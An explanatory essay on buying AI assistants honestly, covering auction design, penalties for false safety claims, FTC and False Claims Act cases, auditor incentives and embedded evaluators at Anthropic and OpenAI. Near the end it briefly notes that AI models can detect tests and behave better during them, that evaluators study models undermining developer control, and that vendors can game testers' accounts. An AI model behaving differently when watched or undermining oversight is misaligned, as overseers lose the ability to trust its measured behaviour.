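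The buyer makes the second payment after delivery, once it has seen the actual quality. This payment cancels the first one, on average, and replaces it with the value of the actual quality minus the runner-up's score. It also includes a proper scoring rule, which rewards an accurate forecast and covers the cost of making it. An inaccurate forecast reduces the second payment, which can be negative, meaning the vendor owes the buyer money.

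In the paper's example, three firms bid to build a website. Their forecasts are worth 175, 125 and 225 to the buyer, and their costs are 72.9, 16 and 224, so their scores (value minus cost) are 102.1, 109 and 1. The second firm wins and initially receives 125 − 102.1 = 22.9. If its forecast is honest, its expected profit is about 109 − 102.1 = 6.9, as in an ordinary second-score auction. The third firm could win by exaggerating its quality, but the buyer would pay for what it delivered, and the firm would expect to lose more than 100.

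Here, a vendor can be sure that honesty is its best strategy only if the other vendors are honest too, whereas in the ordinary second-score auction honesty is best whatever the others do. In simulations with 20 vendors, the auction chose the right vendor more than 95% of the time once the vendors investigated thoroughly enough. With less precise forecasts, it chose the wrong vendor more often and the winner earned less. The losing vendors also had to pay for their own investigations, which might discourage some from taking part. Papakonstantinou and Bogetoft acknowledge that vendors could collude.

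They also assume that the buyer can see exactly what quality it received, whereas the city would have only its test. But a noisy measurement does less harm when it changes the size of the payment than when it determines whether the vendor gets paid at all. If the city paid A for its measured safety rate on 400 cases, minus B's score, A would receive $450,000 on average, and the payment would typically vary by about $11,000 either way. With the lenient pass-or-fail test, an honest A would have a 5% chance of losing the whole $450,000.

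## How large must penalties be, and what if they are limited?

A test after delivery deters a false claim only if the vendor would lose enough by failing it. Suppose A and B bid honestly in the second-score auction, and C claims 100% when its true rate is 70%. C's score is $750,000, but it only has to match A's score of $550,000, so the city pays it $450,000. C spends $250,000 on the work and makes a $200,000 profit. If it had told the truth, it would have lost the tender and earned nothing.

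Let q be the chance that the city catches the lie once C has done the work. If it does, it voids the payment and charges a fine F as well. C's expected profit from lying is

$200,000 − q × ($450,000 + F).

Without a fine, lying stops being profitable when q reaches 44%. When the city tested before the award and couldn't impose a fine, it had to test C every time, because C lost nothing if it lied and failed. After delivery, C has already spent $250,000, and losing that money has the same effect as a fine.

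If the city is less likely to catch the lie, it needs a fine too, and the fine rises quickly.

| Chance of catching the lie | Fine needed on top of the lost payment |
|---|---|
| 44% | none |
| 25% | $350,000 |
| 10% | $1,550,000 |
| 5% | $3,550,000 |
| 1% | $19,550,000 |

At 10%, the fine is more than three times the price of the contract. Few vendors would sign such a contract, and many that did couldn't pay the fine.

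The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ran into this limit in March 2026. It had accused Air AI of misleading entrepreneurs and small businesses with false promises about earnings and refunds. The FTC's proposed order set a judgment of $18 million but suspended most of it because the company and its operators couldn't pay. They owed $50,000, less than 0.3% of the total.

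If C could raise only $300,000 to pay a fine, a $1,550,000 fine would deter it no more than a $300,000 one. If the city caught one lie in ten, C could expect to gain $125,000 by lying. To deter C, the city would have to catch at least 27% of lies.

### When a liar can lose only part of the prize

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk ask how a buyer should choose a winner when penalties are too small to stop every lie. In their model, several candidates compete for a prize. Each candidate knows how much the buyer would gain by choosing it, and the buyer decides based on the candidates' claims. Afterwards the buyer learns the winner's true quality and can destroy a fraction c of what the winner gained. The model has no prices, so it fits a tender in which the city sets a fixed price and vendors compete only on safety.

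The fraction c also accounts for lies that the buyer fails to catch. If the city catches half of all lies and can then take 60% of the winner's profit, c is 0.3. The fraction may also be below 1 because the vendor enjoyed part of the profit before the city acted, or because a court sided with the vendor.

Giving the contract to the vendor with the highest claim can reward lying when penalties are limited. Suppose there are three vendors, each equally likely to have any safety rate between 70% and 100%, and c is one half. If its two rivals are honest, a vendor at 80% wins only one time in nine by telling the truth. If it claims 100%, it wins every time and keeps half the profit, so it does better by lying. The same is true of every vendor below about 91%.

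Once those vendors all claim 100%, the better vendors also gain more by lying. A vendor at 95% can win with an honest claim only if both rivals are between 91% and 95%, which happens less than 2% of the time. If it claims 100%, it wins at least a third of the time and keeps half the profit. Even a vendor at 99% does better by lying. Every vendor ends up claiming 100%, so the city chooses at random and gets an average safety rate of 85%, even if it catches every liar.

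To find out what a better rule could achieve, let g(x) be the chance that an honest vendor with safety rate x wins, and let v be its profit from winning. The worst possible rate is a and the best is b. An honest vendor can expect v × g(x). A vendor that copies the best vendor's claim wins with probability g(b) but keeps only a fraction 1 − c of the profit. Honesty therefore requires

v × g(x) ≥ v × (1 − c) × g(b) for every x.

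The v cancels, so making the contract more valuable doesn't help or hurt. Applied to the worst vendor, the condition becomes

g(b) / g(a) ≤ 1 / (1 − c).

The best vendor can be at most twice as likely to win as the worst if c is one half, and at most 1.11 times as likely if c is 0.1. A city that wants honest claims must give weak vendors a real chance of winning and limit the chances of strong ones.

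When there are few vendors and the penalty is heavy, the best way to do this is to limit the range of claims. The city announces a floor and a ceiling, picks the vendor with the highest claim in that range, and breaks ties by lot. Vendors below the floor may claim the floor without penalty. With three vendors and c at 0.9, I calculate a floor of about 85.1% and a ceiling of about 95.2%. C would claim the floor and have an 8.5% chance of winning, averaged over the rivals it might face. If it claimed the ceiling, it would win 85% of the time but keep only a tenth of the profit, so it would gain nothing by lying.

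When the penalty is lighter or there are more vendors, the floor and ceiling meet, and the city should draw lots from a shortlist. With three vendors and c at one half, the cutoff is about 87.6%. The city shortlists every vendor that claims more than that, adds each of the others with 46% probability, and picks a winner at random from the list. If the list is empty, it picks at random from all three. A vendor above the cutoff wins 47% of the time on average, and one below it wins 24%.

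| Fraction c a liar loses | Best vendor's odds relative to the worst | Average safety rate of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 85.4% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 87.6% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 92.0% |

If the city could see the true rates, it would average 92.5%. A heavy penalty gets it most of the way to that average, but with a light penalty even the best rule does little better than a random draw.

Adding bidders can't make up for a small penalty. As the number of bidders grows, a weak vendor's chance of winning shrinks, and the city has to reduce a strong vendor's chance in the same proportion to keep the weak one honest. In this example, with c at one half, the city does as well with two vendors as with 200.

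Under both rules, honesty is a vendor's best choice only on average across the rivals it might face. If C learned that one rival was above the shortlist cutoff and one below, it would gain slightly by lying, so the city has to keep claims sealed. To set the cutoffs, the city also has to know roughly how common each safety rate is.

A real tender has prices, so the city can influence vendors in other ways, such as by asking for a deposit. But limited penalties remain a problem. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk point to related research on buyers whose contractors can escape their obligations, for instance through bankruptcy. These buyers also have to leave weak contractors some profit to stop them from bidding too aggressively.

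### What a contract can put at stake

The city can increase what a liar loses by writing penalties into the contract. With a warranty, the vendor promises to fix the assistant or refund some money if the assistant falls short. A warranty costs an honest vendor little, but it gives the city little protection if C has closed down by the time the city complains.

The city can avoid having to recover money from a vendor by withholding part of the payment until the assistant passes a test. Withholding 20%, or $90,000, would not be enough, because C would still earn $110,000 by lying even if the city were certain to catch it. To make lying unprofitable, the city would have to withhold $200,000, or 44% of the price, and catch the lie every time.

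With a performance bond, a bank or insurer promises to pay the buyer up to a fixed sum if the vendor fails to deliver, and then tries to recover the money from the vendor. If C could lose both the $450,000 payment and a $450,000 bond, the city would need to catch the lie only 22% of the time. But a bond deters C only if C ends up paying. If C has no assets, the insurer bears the loss, and the city is compensated for a bad assistant but hasn't prevented the lie. The insurer therefore has reason to ask for collateral before issuing the bond.

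The city could also exclude a liar from future tenders. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk cite a case from reports on the US Agency for International Development. An organisation delivering aid for the agency found that a vendor had made about $106,000 by tampering with more than 55,000 food baskets for Syria, and the vendor was barred from further work. For exclusion to replace the $1,550,000 fine, C would have to lose the profit on almost eight contracts like the city's. But an honest C never wins against A and B, so exclusion from tenders against them would cost it only the profits from future lies. The threat is stronger against vendors that also have honest business to lose.

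### The False Claims Act

Under the False Claims Act, the US government can sue contractors who knowingly submit false claims for payment. Summit 7's *What is the False Claims Act?* notes that a contractor may have to pay three times the damages. If a similar law covered the city's contract, and a court valued the missing 30 percentage points of safety at $300,000, C would owe $900,000. A 22% chance of detection would be enough to deter C.

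The Act also makes detection more likely, because private individuals may sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. When the defence contractor MORSECORP settled a cybersecurity case for $4.6 million in 2025, the whistleblower's share was $851,000, according to the Justice Department. This could matter a great deal for AI, because an engineer at C who saw the internal test results would know that the true rate was 70% long before any auditor did.

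Reporting an inflated safety rate closely resembles what one Navy contractor was accused of doing with a security score. The US Navy required LOGZONE, a logistics company, to grade itself against 110 security controls. DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026) reports that the company gave itself a perfect 110 in October 2021. In 2024, government assessors gave it −170, on a scale that runs down to −203. LOGZONE had received more than $682,000 under the two contracts involved. It agreed to pay $507,144, of which $253,572 was restitution, without admitting liability. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* also describes the claims as allegations only.

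The total is exactly twice the restitution. If restitution equals what a contractor gains by lying, paying back twice that amount deters lying only if the government catches at least half of all liars. It probably catches far fewer. JD Supra's *The DOJ’s Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples* cites a tally of fifteen cybersecurity settlements under the Act, nine of them in the 2025 fiscal year. Undiscovered lies leave no record, so the detection rate is unknown.

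The False Claims Act is actively enforced, with more than $1.8 billion in settlements and judgments in the first half of 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). But most of the money comes from health care. According to Steptoe, about $1.1 billion of the more than $6.8 billion recovered in fiscal 2025 came from other fields.

The government can also use the Act against false statements in bids. The Justice Department's *Government contractor resolves False Claims Act allegations* describes a $600,000 settlement with General Dynamics Mission Systems over proposals that a company it had acquired sent to four agencies. The Act also covers the security of the products a contractor sells, as well as the contractor's own security. Mintz reports that in July 2025, Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million over the security of products it had sold to federal agencies.

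An AI vendor's error rate would be harder to litigate. In *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, Fina and Suzor (2025) list what the government would have to prove. The claim must be false, but a model can give wrong answers without anyone having lied about it. The contractor must have known the claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, but it could say the fault emerged on its own after deployment. The falsehood must also be material, which means the government would have refused to pay if it had known. A contractor could reply that the agency knew AI makes mistakes and bought it anyway.

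The evidence may also disappear if the vendor has retrained the model since the award, because the version it made the claim about may no longer exist. If officials acted on the model's advice, the vendor can also defend itself by blaming their judgement for the harm.

The city could answer many of these defences in the contract. It could name the test and the required rate, make payment conditional on achieving that rate on that test, and require the vendor to keep a copy of the tested version. C could hardly argue that a 95% rate was immaterial if the contract said the city would not pay without it. The city would still have to prove what C knew to punish fraud, but it could withhold payment without that proof.

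### False claims about AI products

Consumer-protection law has produced more cases about AI itself. Regulators can act against a company's advertising without buying anything from it, and their cases often protect business customers too.

Workado advertised that its tool could tell AI writing from human writing with 98% accuracy. In an April 2025 complaint, the FTC alleged that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, and that Workado had trained or fine-tuned the model only for academic text. Workado paid no fine. The FTC's final order that August requires the company to have reliable evidence for any claim about effectiveness and to keep that evidence. Each later violation could cost up to $53,088, so the penalty falls mainly on repeat offenders.

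Public test results contradicted the claims of another company, IntelliVision, which said its facial recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias" and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. IntelliVision had submitted an algorithm to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that tests such software. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* explains that the algorithm did not rank in the top 100 in the agency's tests. The FTC also alleged that the company falsely claimed to have trained its software on millions of faces. The case ended in January 2025 with an order restricting what IntelliVision may say about its products.

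Exposing Evolv took much longer. Its AI scanners screen people for weapons at schools, hospitals and stadiums, and the company had said they would detect all weapons. In 2022, the BBC reported on tests in which the scanners could not reliably detect guns or bombs. The results came out because a security-analysis company filed a freedom of information request. That October, the scanners at a school missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. After officials turned up the sensitivity, half of all alarms were false, according to the FTC.

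In November 2024, the FTC proposed a settlement that barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Evolv paid nothing and admitted no wrongdoing. Government Technology reports that Baltimore's public schools had signed a four-year, $5.46 million contract earlier that year, while the FTC was investigating. The settlement didn't let them cancel it because they had signed after June 2023.

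Evolv doesn't seem to have lost many customers either. NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* describes strong loyalty among schools and venues, which report that the scanners do find weapons. Some customers may have judged the product good enough from their own results, and others may have been reluctant to replace equipment they had already installed. A vendor that expected this reaction would worry little about its reputation.

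Texas brought what its attorney general called the first case of its kind against Pieces Technologies, which sells hospitals software that summarises patients' records. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Supporting that figure would take about 300,000 error-free cases, by the calculation for rare harms. The state judged the company's accuracy figures "likely inaccurate" after an investigation that, according to the company, included an interview and extensive documents about its method. Healthcare Dive reports that an AI model first flagged suspicious summaries in a random sample, and a doctor then reviewed those. If doctors saw only flagged summaries, they would not have counted any errors that the flagging model missed.

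Pieces denied wrongdoing and said that its figures were accurate and that the industry had no standard way to classify such errors. It settled in September 2024 without a fine, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review. For five years, Pieces must explain how it defines and calculates any accuracy figure it advertises, and warn customers about known harmful uses. It may ask to end the agreement after one year.

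Some recent cases have involved more money. In August 2026, Cox Media Group and two other firms agreed to final orders for falsely claiming to offer an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". They are paying a total of $930,000, according to the FTC (2026). Such payments are hard to get without a settlement, because the FTC would have had to win a cease-and-desist order in its own proceedings and then sue in federal court for the money (DLA Piper, 2026).

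According to Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC now does less about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false statements about them. It could still act against a vendor that inflated its safety rate, but a vendor that sold an unsafe assistant and said nothing about its safety would have less to fear.

Evolv, Pieces and Workado paid no money, so the orders gave other companies little reason to expect a first false claim to be expensive. A city can't rely on regulators for the missing $1,550,000 fine and has to put most of the money at stake through its own contract.

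### The cost to honest vendors

Heavier penalties would also frighten honest vendors, because a noisy test sometimes fails them. Suppose the test always catches C but also fails an honest A 5% of the time. The city could test every winner and take $200,000 from any that failed, or test one winner in ten and take $2 million, counting the lost payment. Either policy is just enough to deter C, and either costs A $10,000 on average, out of an expected profit of $50,000.

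A large vendor can absorb a rare $2 million fine, but a small one might go bankrupt, so a careful owner with something to lose would not bid. An owner with nothing to lose might bid anyway, since bankruptcy would wipe out most of the fine. Very large fines can therefore drive away small honest vendors and keep reckless ones. Frequent tests with moderate penalties avoid much of this problem.

Deposits have a similar cost. A vendor that pays 8% to tie up $450,000 for a year will ask for $36,000 more. If all three vendors face the same cost, A still wins, but the city's gain falls from $500,000 to $464,000. At the prices used earlier, that $36,000 would have paid for testing all three assistants before the award. If A were a start-up that had to pay 20%, its best score would fall to $460,000, and B would win with $464,000 because it could borrow at 8%.

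Weak penalties hurt honest vendors too. When C's lie succeeds, A loses a contract that would have earned it $50,000. An FTC official announcing the Workado case likewise said that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate AI providers to reach customers.

The city can penalize small mistakes less by making the penalty proportional to the overstatement. If it tests half of all winners, it could charge $20,000 for each point by which the claim exceeds the measured rate. An honest vendor whose measured rate fell one point below its claim by bad luck would pay $20,000. C would owe $600,000 if it claimed 100% and was tested, or $300,000 on average, which is more than the $200,000 it could earn. The charge per point is the city's $10,000 credit per point divided by the chance of a test, so a city that tested every winner could charge $10,000.

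None of these penalties applies to a vendor that makes no checkable claims. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) explains that the Texas settlement requires Pieces to publish its definitions and methods only if it advertises a metric or benchmark, and lets it hire an independent auditor instead. Pieces could avoid this duty by not advertising any metrics or benchmarks. Brinsa's *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (2026) argues that an FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies could turn their voluntary safety statements into evidence against them. A company that expected this might write shorter and vaguer statements.

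Although a regulator can't easily make a company advertise a number, a city choosing a vendor can treat a claim like "highly accurate" as a missing test result and score the vendor at 70%.

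## Who should do the testing, and why would testers be honest?

Fines and withheld payments work only if somebody measures the safety rate honestly. Suppose the city asks each bidder for an independent test result. Vendor C, whose assistant is 70% safe, will look for a tester that is likely to report 95%. The tester knows that C is paying it and probably won't hire it again after an honest report. It can also save the $24,000 that a proper test costs by making up the result.

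C could go further and bribe the tester. If C wins with a claim of 95% and nobody catches it, it earns $150,000. Suppose the city has a second tester repeat a share b of all tests before the award, and a tester caught in a false report loses future profits worth L. The false report is worth at most (1 − b) × $150,000 to C, and it costs the tester b × L on average. The two can't strike a deal if

L ≥ $150,000 × (1 − b) / b.

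If the city repeats one test in five, the tester needs $600,000 of future profits at stake. If it repeats half of them, $150,000 is enough. The city would have to fine C the same amounts if C did its own testing, so hiring an auditor doesn't remove the need for checks and penalties. Hiring one helps because a tester with hundreds of clients may have $600,000 to lose when C doesn't.

Credit-rating agencies face similar pressure. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

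### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there that could pollute heavily have had to hire an auditor, who takes readings in three seasons and reports them to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, and a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

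The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010. Under this system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

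The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges took readings at a sample of these plants too. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, the auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% of them between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' figures. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

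The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from choosing better firms. Some false reporting continued, though. For particulate matter, 39% of the auditors' readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. Most of the drop was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded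 the limit tenfold. Plants therefore cleaned up where an honest report was likely to get them punished. Similarly, a city that tests its vendors honestly but pays them the same whatever the result shouldn't expect safer assistants.

### What could a city copy?

The experiment was too small to test each change separately. The best clue about any single change comes from the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But all the auditors in the new system got the bonus at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the randomised results.

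Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. If no one checks their work, auditors who earn more can keep the money or share it with the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, repeat readings do little to stop auditors from seeking a reputation for leniency. A city that copied only the central payment would have no reason to expect an 80% drop in false reports.

For a chatbot that answers questions about permits, the city can easily copy the first two changes by choosing a tester at random from a panel and paying it a flat fee. Repeat tests may be easier than in Gujarat because nobody has to visit a plant. A second tester can ask a saved copy of the chatbot the same questions and grade the answers again. At the prices used earlier, repeating a 1,000-question test costs $6,000, so repeating one test in five adds an average of $1,200 per test.

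An accuracy bonus would be harder to copy. In Gujarat, the auditors and the colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places by the same standard procedure. Two AI testers with their own questions and their own definitions of a harmful error could honestly report scores of 95% and 88%. If the city paid them for agreeing, it might reward whichever tester was better at guessing the other's answer. Before offering the bonus, the city would have to give both testers the same questions and grading guide, and keep these secret from the vendors.

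A lottery also needs plenty of testers who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the nonprofits and government institutes that test the most advanced AI models have only a few hundred full-time staff between them. Many also specialise in particular risks. Apollo Research mostly looks for deception and SecureBio for biological risks, so drawing lots between them would make little sense.

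The law required plants in Gujarat to submit audits, although about 30% of those in the study filed none in a given year. But AI developers mostly take part in testing voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues warn that testers may soften their findings to keep access to future models, so paying testers from a central fund would solve only part of the problem.

### Choosing a tester

The buyer has the simplest reason to want the truth, because it bears the consequences of using the assistant. Its staff may still prefer good news about a project they have backed, as the accuracy figures for New York's chatbot suggest. The larger problem is that a city may buy only one assistant every few years, so it never gets good at testing them.

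A pool of buyers can afford more expertise. Ten cities choosing among A, B and C could share the $36,000 test for $3,600 each, plus the cost of some questions about their own by-laws. Members of the GovAI Coalition already share a disclosure form and could organise this. Each city would be tempted to let the others pay, so the pool should probably charge its members a subscription. It would also have to keep its questions secret, because one leak would spoil the test for everyone.

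Government testing institutes don't depend on fees from vendors. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it publishes more than most government testers, though still a limited amount. But these institutes concentrate on national priorities such as security, and they are unlikely to check what a chatbot tells a shopkeeper about permits. They are most useful to a city when they publish results for products it might buy, as the American standards agency did for facial recognition software.

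A certifier can cheaply test a product once for hundreds of buyers, but the vendor usually pays. That arrangement failed in Gujarat, and Brundage and colleagues say it led financial auditors to rubber-stamp accounts before the 2008 crisis. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work on standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. An auditor's pay should never depend on its findings, and no single client should provide too much of its income. Other professions often set that limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor of the few companies that build the most advanced models would struggle to stay below the limit, while a certifier of city chatbots could have dozens of clients.

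They also list other possible funding sources, including regulators, industry-wide levies and insurers, but recommend none of them yet because there is little evidence on how well they work. In the running example, insurers have a clear reason to pay for testing, since a company issuing a $450,000 bond on C's performance would much rather learn about the 70% before it signs.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an audit proves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level, recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and consider the top two infeasible for now. Several of them work for organisations that test AI, including METR, Apollo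 Research and Transluce, and would benefit if governments required more audits. But they criticise the terms on which those organisations work.

### Evaluators inside the company

An outside tester can measure how often a finished assistant makes mistakes, but it can't see how the developer uses its models before release or responds when one misbehaves. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise before release and depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. It proposes letting outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo Research is one of the organisations that would do this work.

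Anthropic began doing this in October 2026 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff have workspace and equipment at the company and can use its internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their published conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive details.

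Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Independent evaluators are supposed to read the unpublished material and tell the public what they conclude. Anthropic says they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

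OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes plans for a team of six to spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.

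OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the pilot falls short of the promise.

Brundage and colleagues say that organisations of this kind generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. But an evaluator that took no money from Anthropic would still need Anthropic's permission to work inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, responds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's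 disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

An evaluator that works with several developers depends less on any one of them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. If one developer had ended METR's access, METR could have kept working with the other three and told the public what had happened.

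### An outsider checks a vendor's claim

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show what this kind of access can achieve. Anthropic had concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. In October, METR reviewed the section on misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do great harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training.

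A reader who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed this reason. If the risk is low because the models are weak, the conclusion may not hold for the next, stronger model.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger that AI might speed up AI research too much. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

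The public and private versions of the report differed in tone. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may well have been true, but it left a different impression from the private one, and an outsider who saw only the public version couldn't have noticed the difference.

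The public still had to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators were free to say so and to list what was missing. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the full report, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused in a letter of December 4, saying the missing material could help other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

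METR's criticisms are some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic, since a captured auditor would probably have been kinder. But they don't show what would happen if METR found something that could cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Anthropic could end the arrangement, though it would have to explain why, and customters might suspect that METR had found a serious problem.

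A city can learn from these reports whether a developer's account of its own safety work is accurate. Apollo Research has negotiated the right to explain publicly how OpenAI limited Apollo's work, and a buyer should read any such explanation first. But none of the reports contains a safety rate for a chatbot that answers questions about permits. If vendor C builds its assistant on a Claude model and the assistant is wrong 30% of the time, the city won't learn that from METR's findings about Anthropic.

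### Why AI is harder to audit than a smokestack

Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls on the day and switch them off afterwards. An AI vendor that knows which account the tester is using can do much the same, for instance by having a second model check only that account's answers. The city's testers should therefore use the assistant through the same web page as residents. AI models can also increasingly detect tests, and may behave better during them than in ordinary use.

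The result also depends on how the vendor sets up the model. Two vendors can build on the same model and get very different safety rates if one gives it the current by-laws and the other gives it the 2019 version. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to test one component and draw conclusions about the whole system. A certificate for the underlying model is useful background, but the city still needs to test the assistant as its residents will use it.

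Finally, a vendor may replace its model within a month of an audit, whereas a smokestack changes little in that time. Brundage and colleagues say an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each certificate to name the version, settings and type of deployment it covers, and to lapse automatically when something important changes. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should make a certificate lapse.

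The city can also look for changes itself. Grading 400 answers a month at $6 each would cost $28,800 a year. Suppose the city uses the lenient limit of 27 errors for a claim of 95%. If A's assistant slipped to 85%, it would make about 60 errors and almost certainly fail the next test. If it slipped to 93%, it would fail only about half the time. Even if the assistant never changed, A could have up to a 46% chance of failing at least one of 12 monthly tests through bad luck. The city should therefore respond to a single failure with a larger test, and penalize the vendor only if it fails that one too.

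The vendor's servers receive every question the city asks, so each monthly test should use a fresh sample of residents' own questions.
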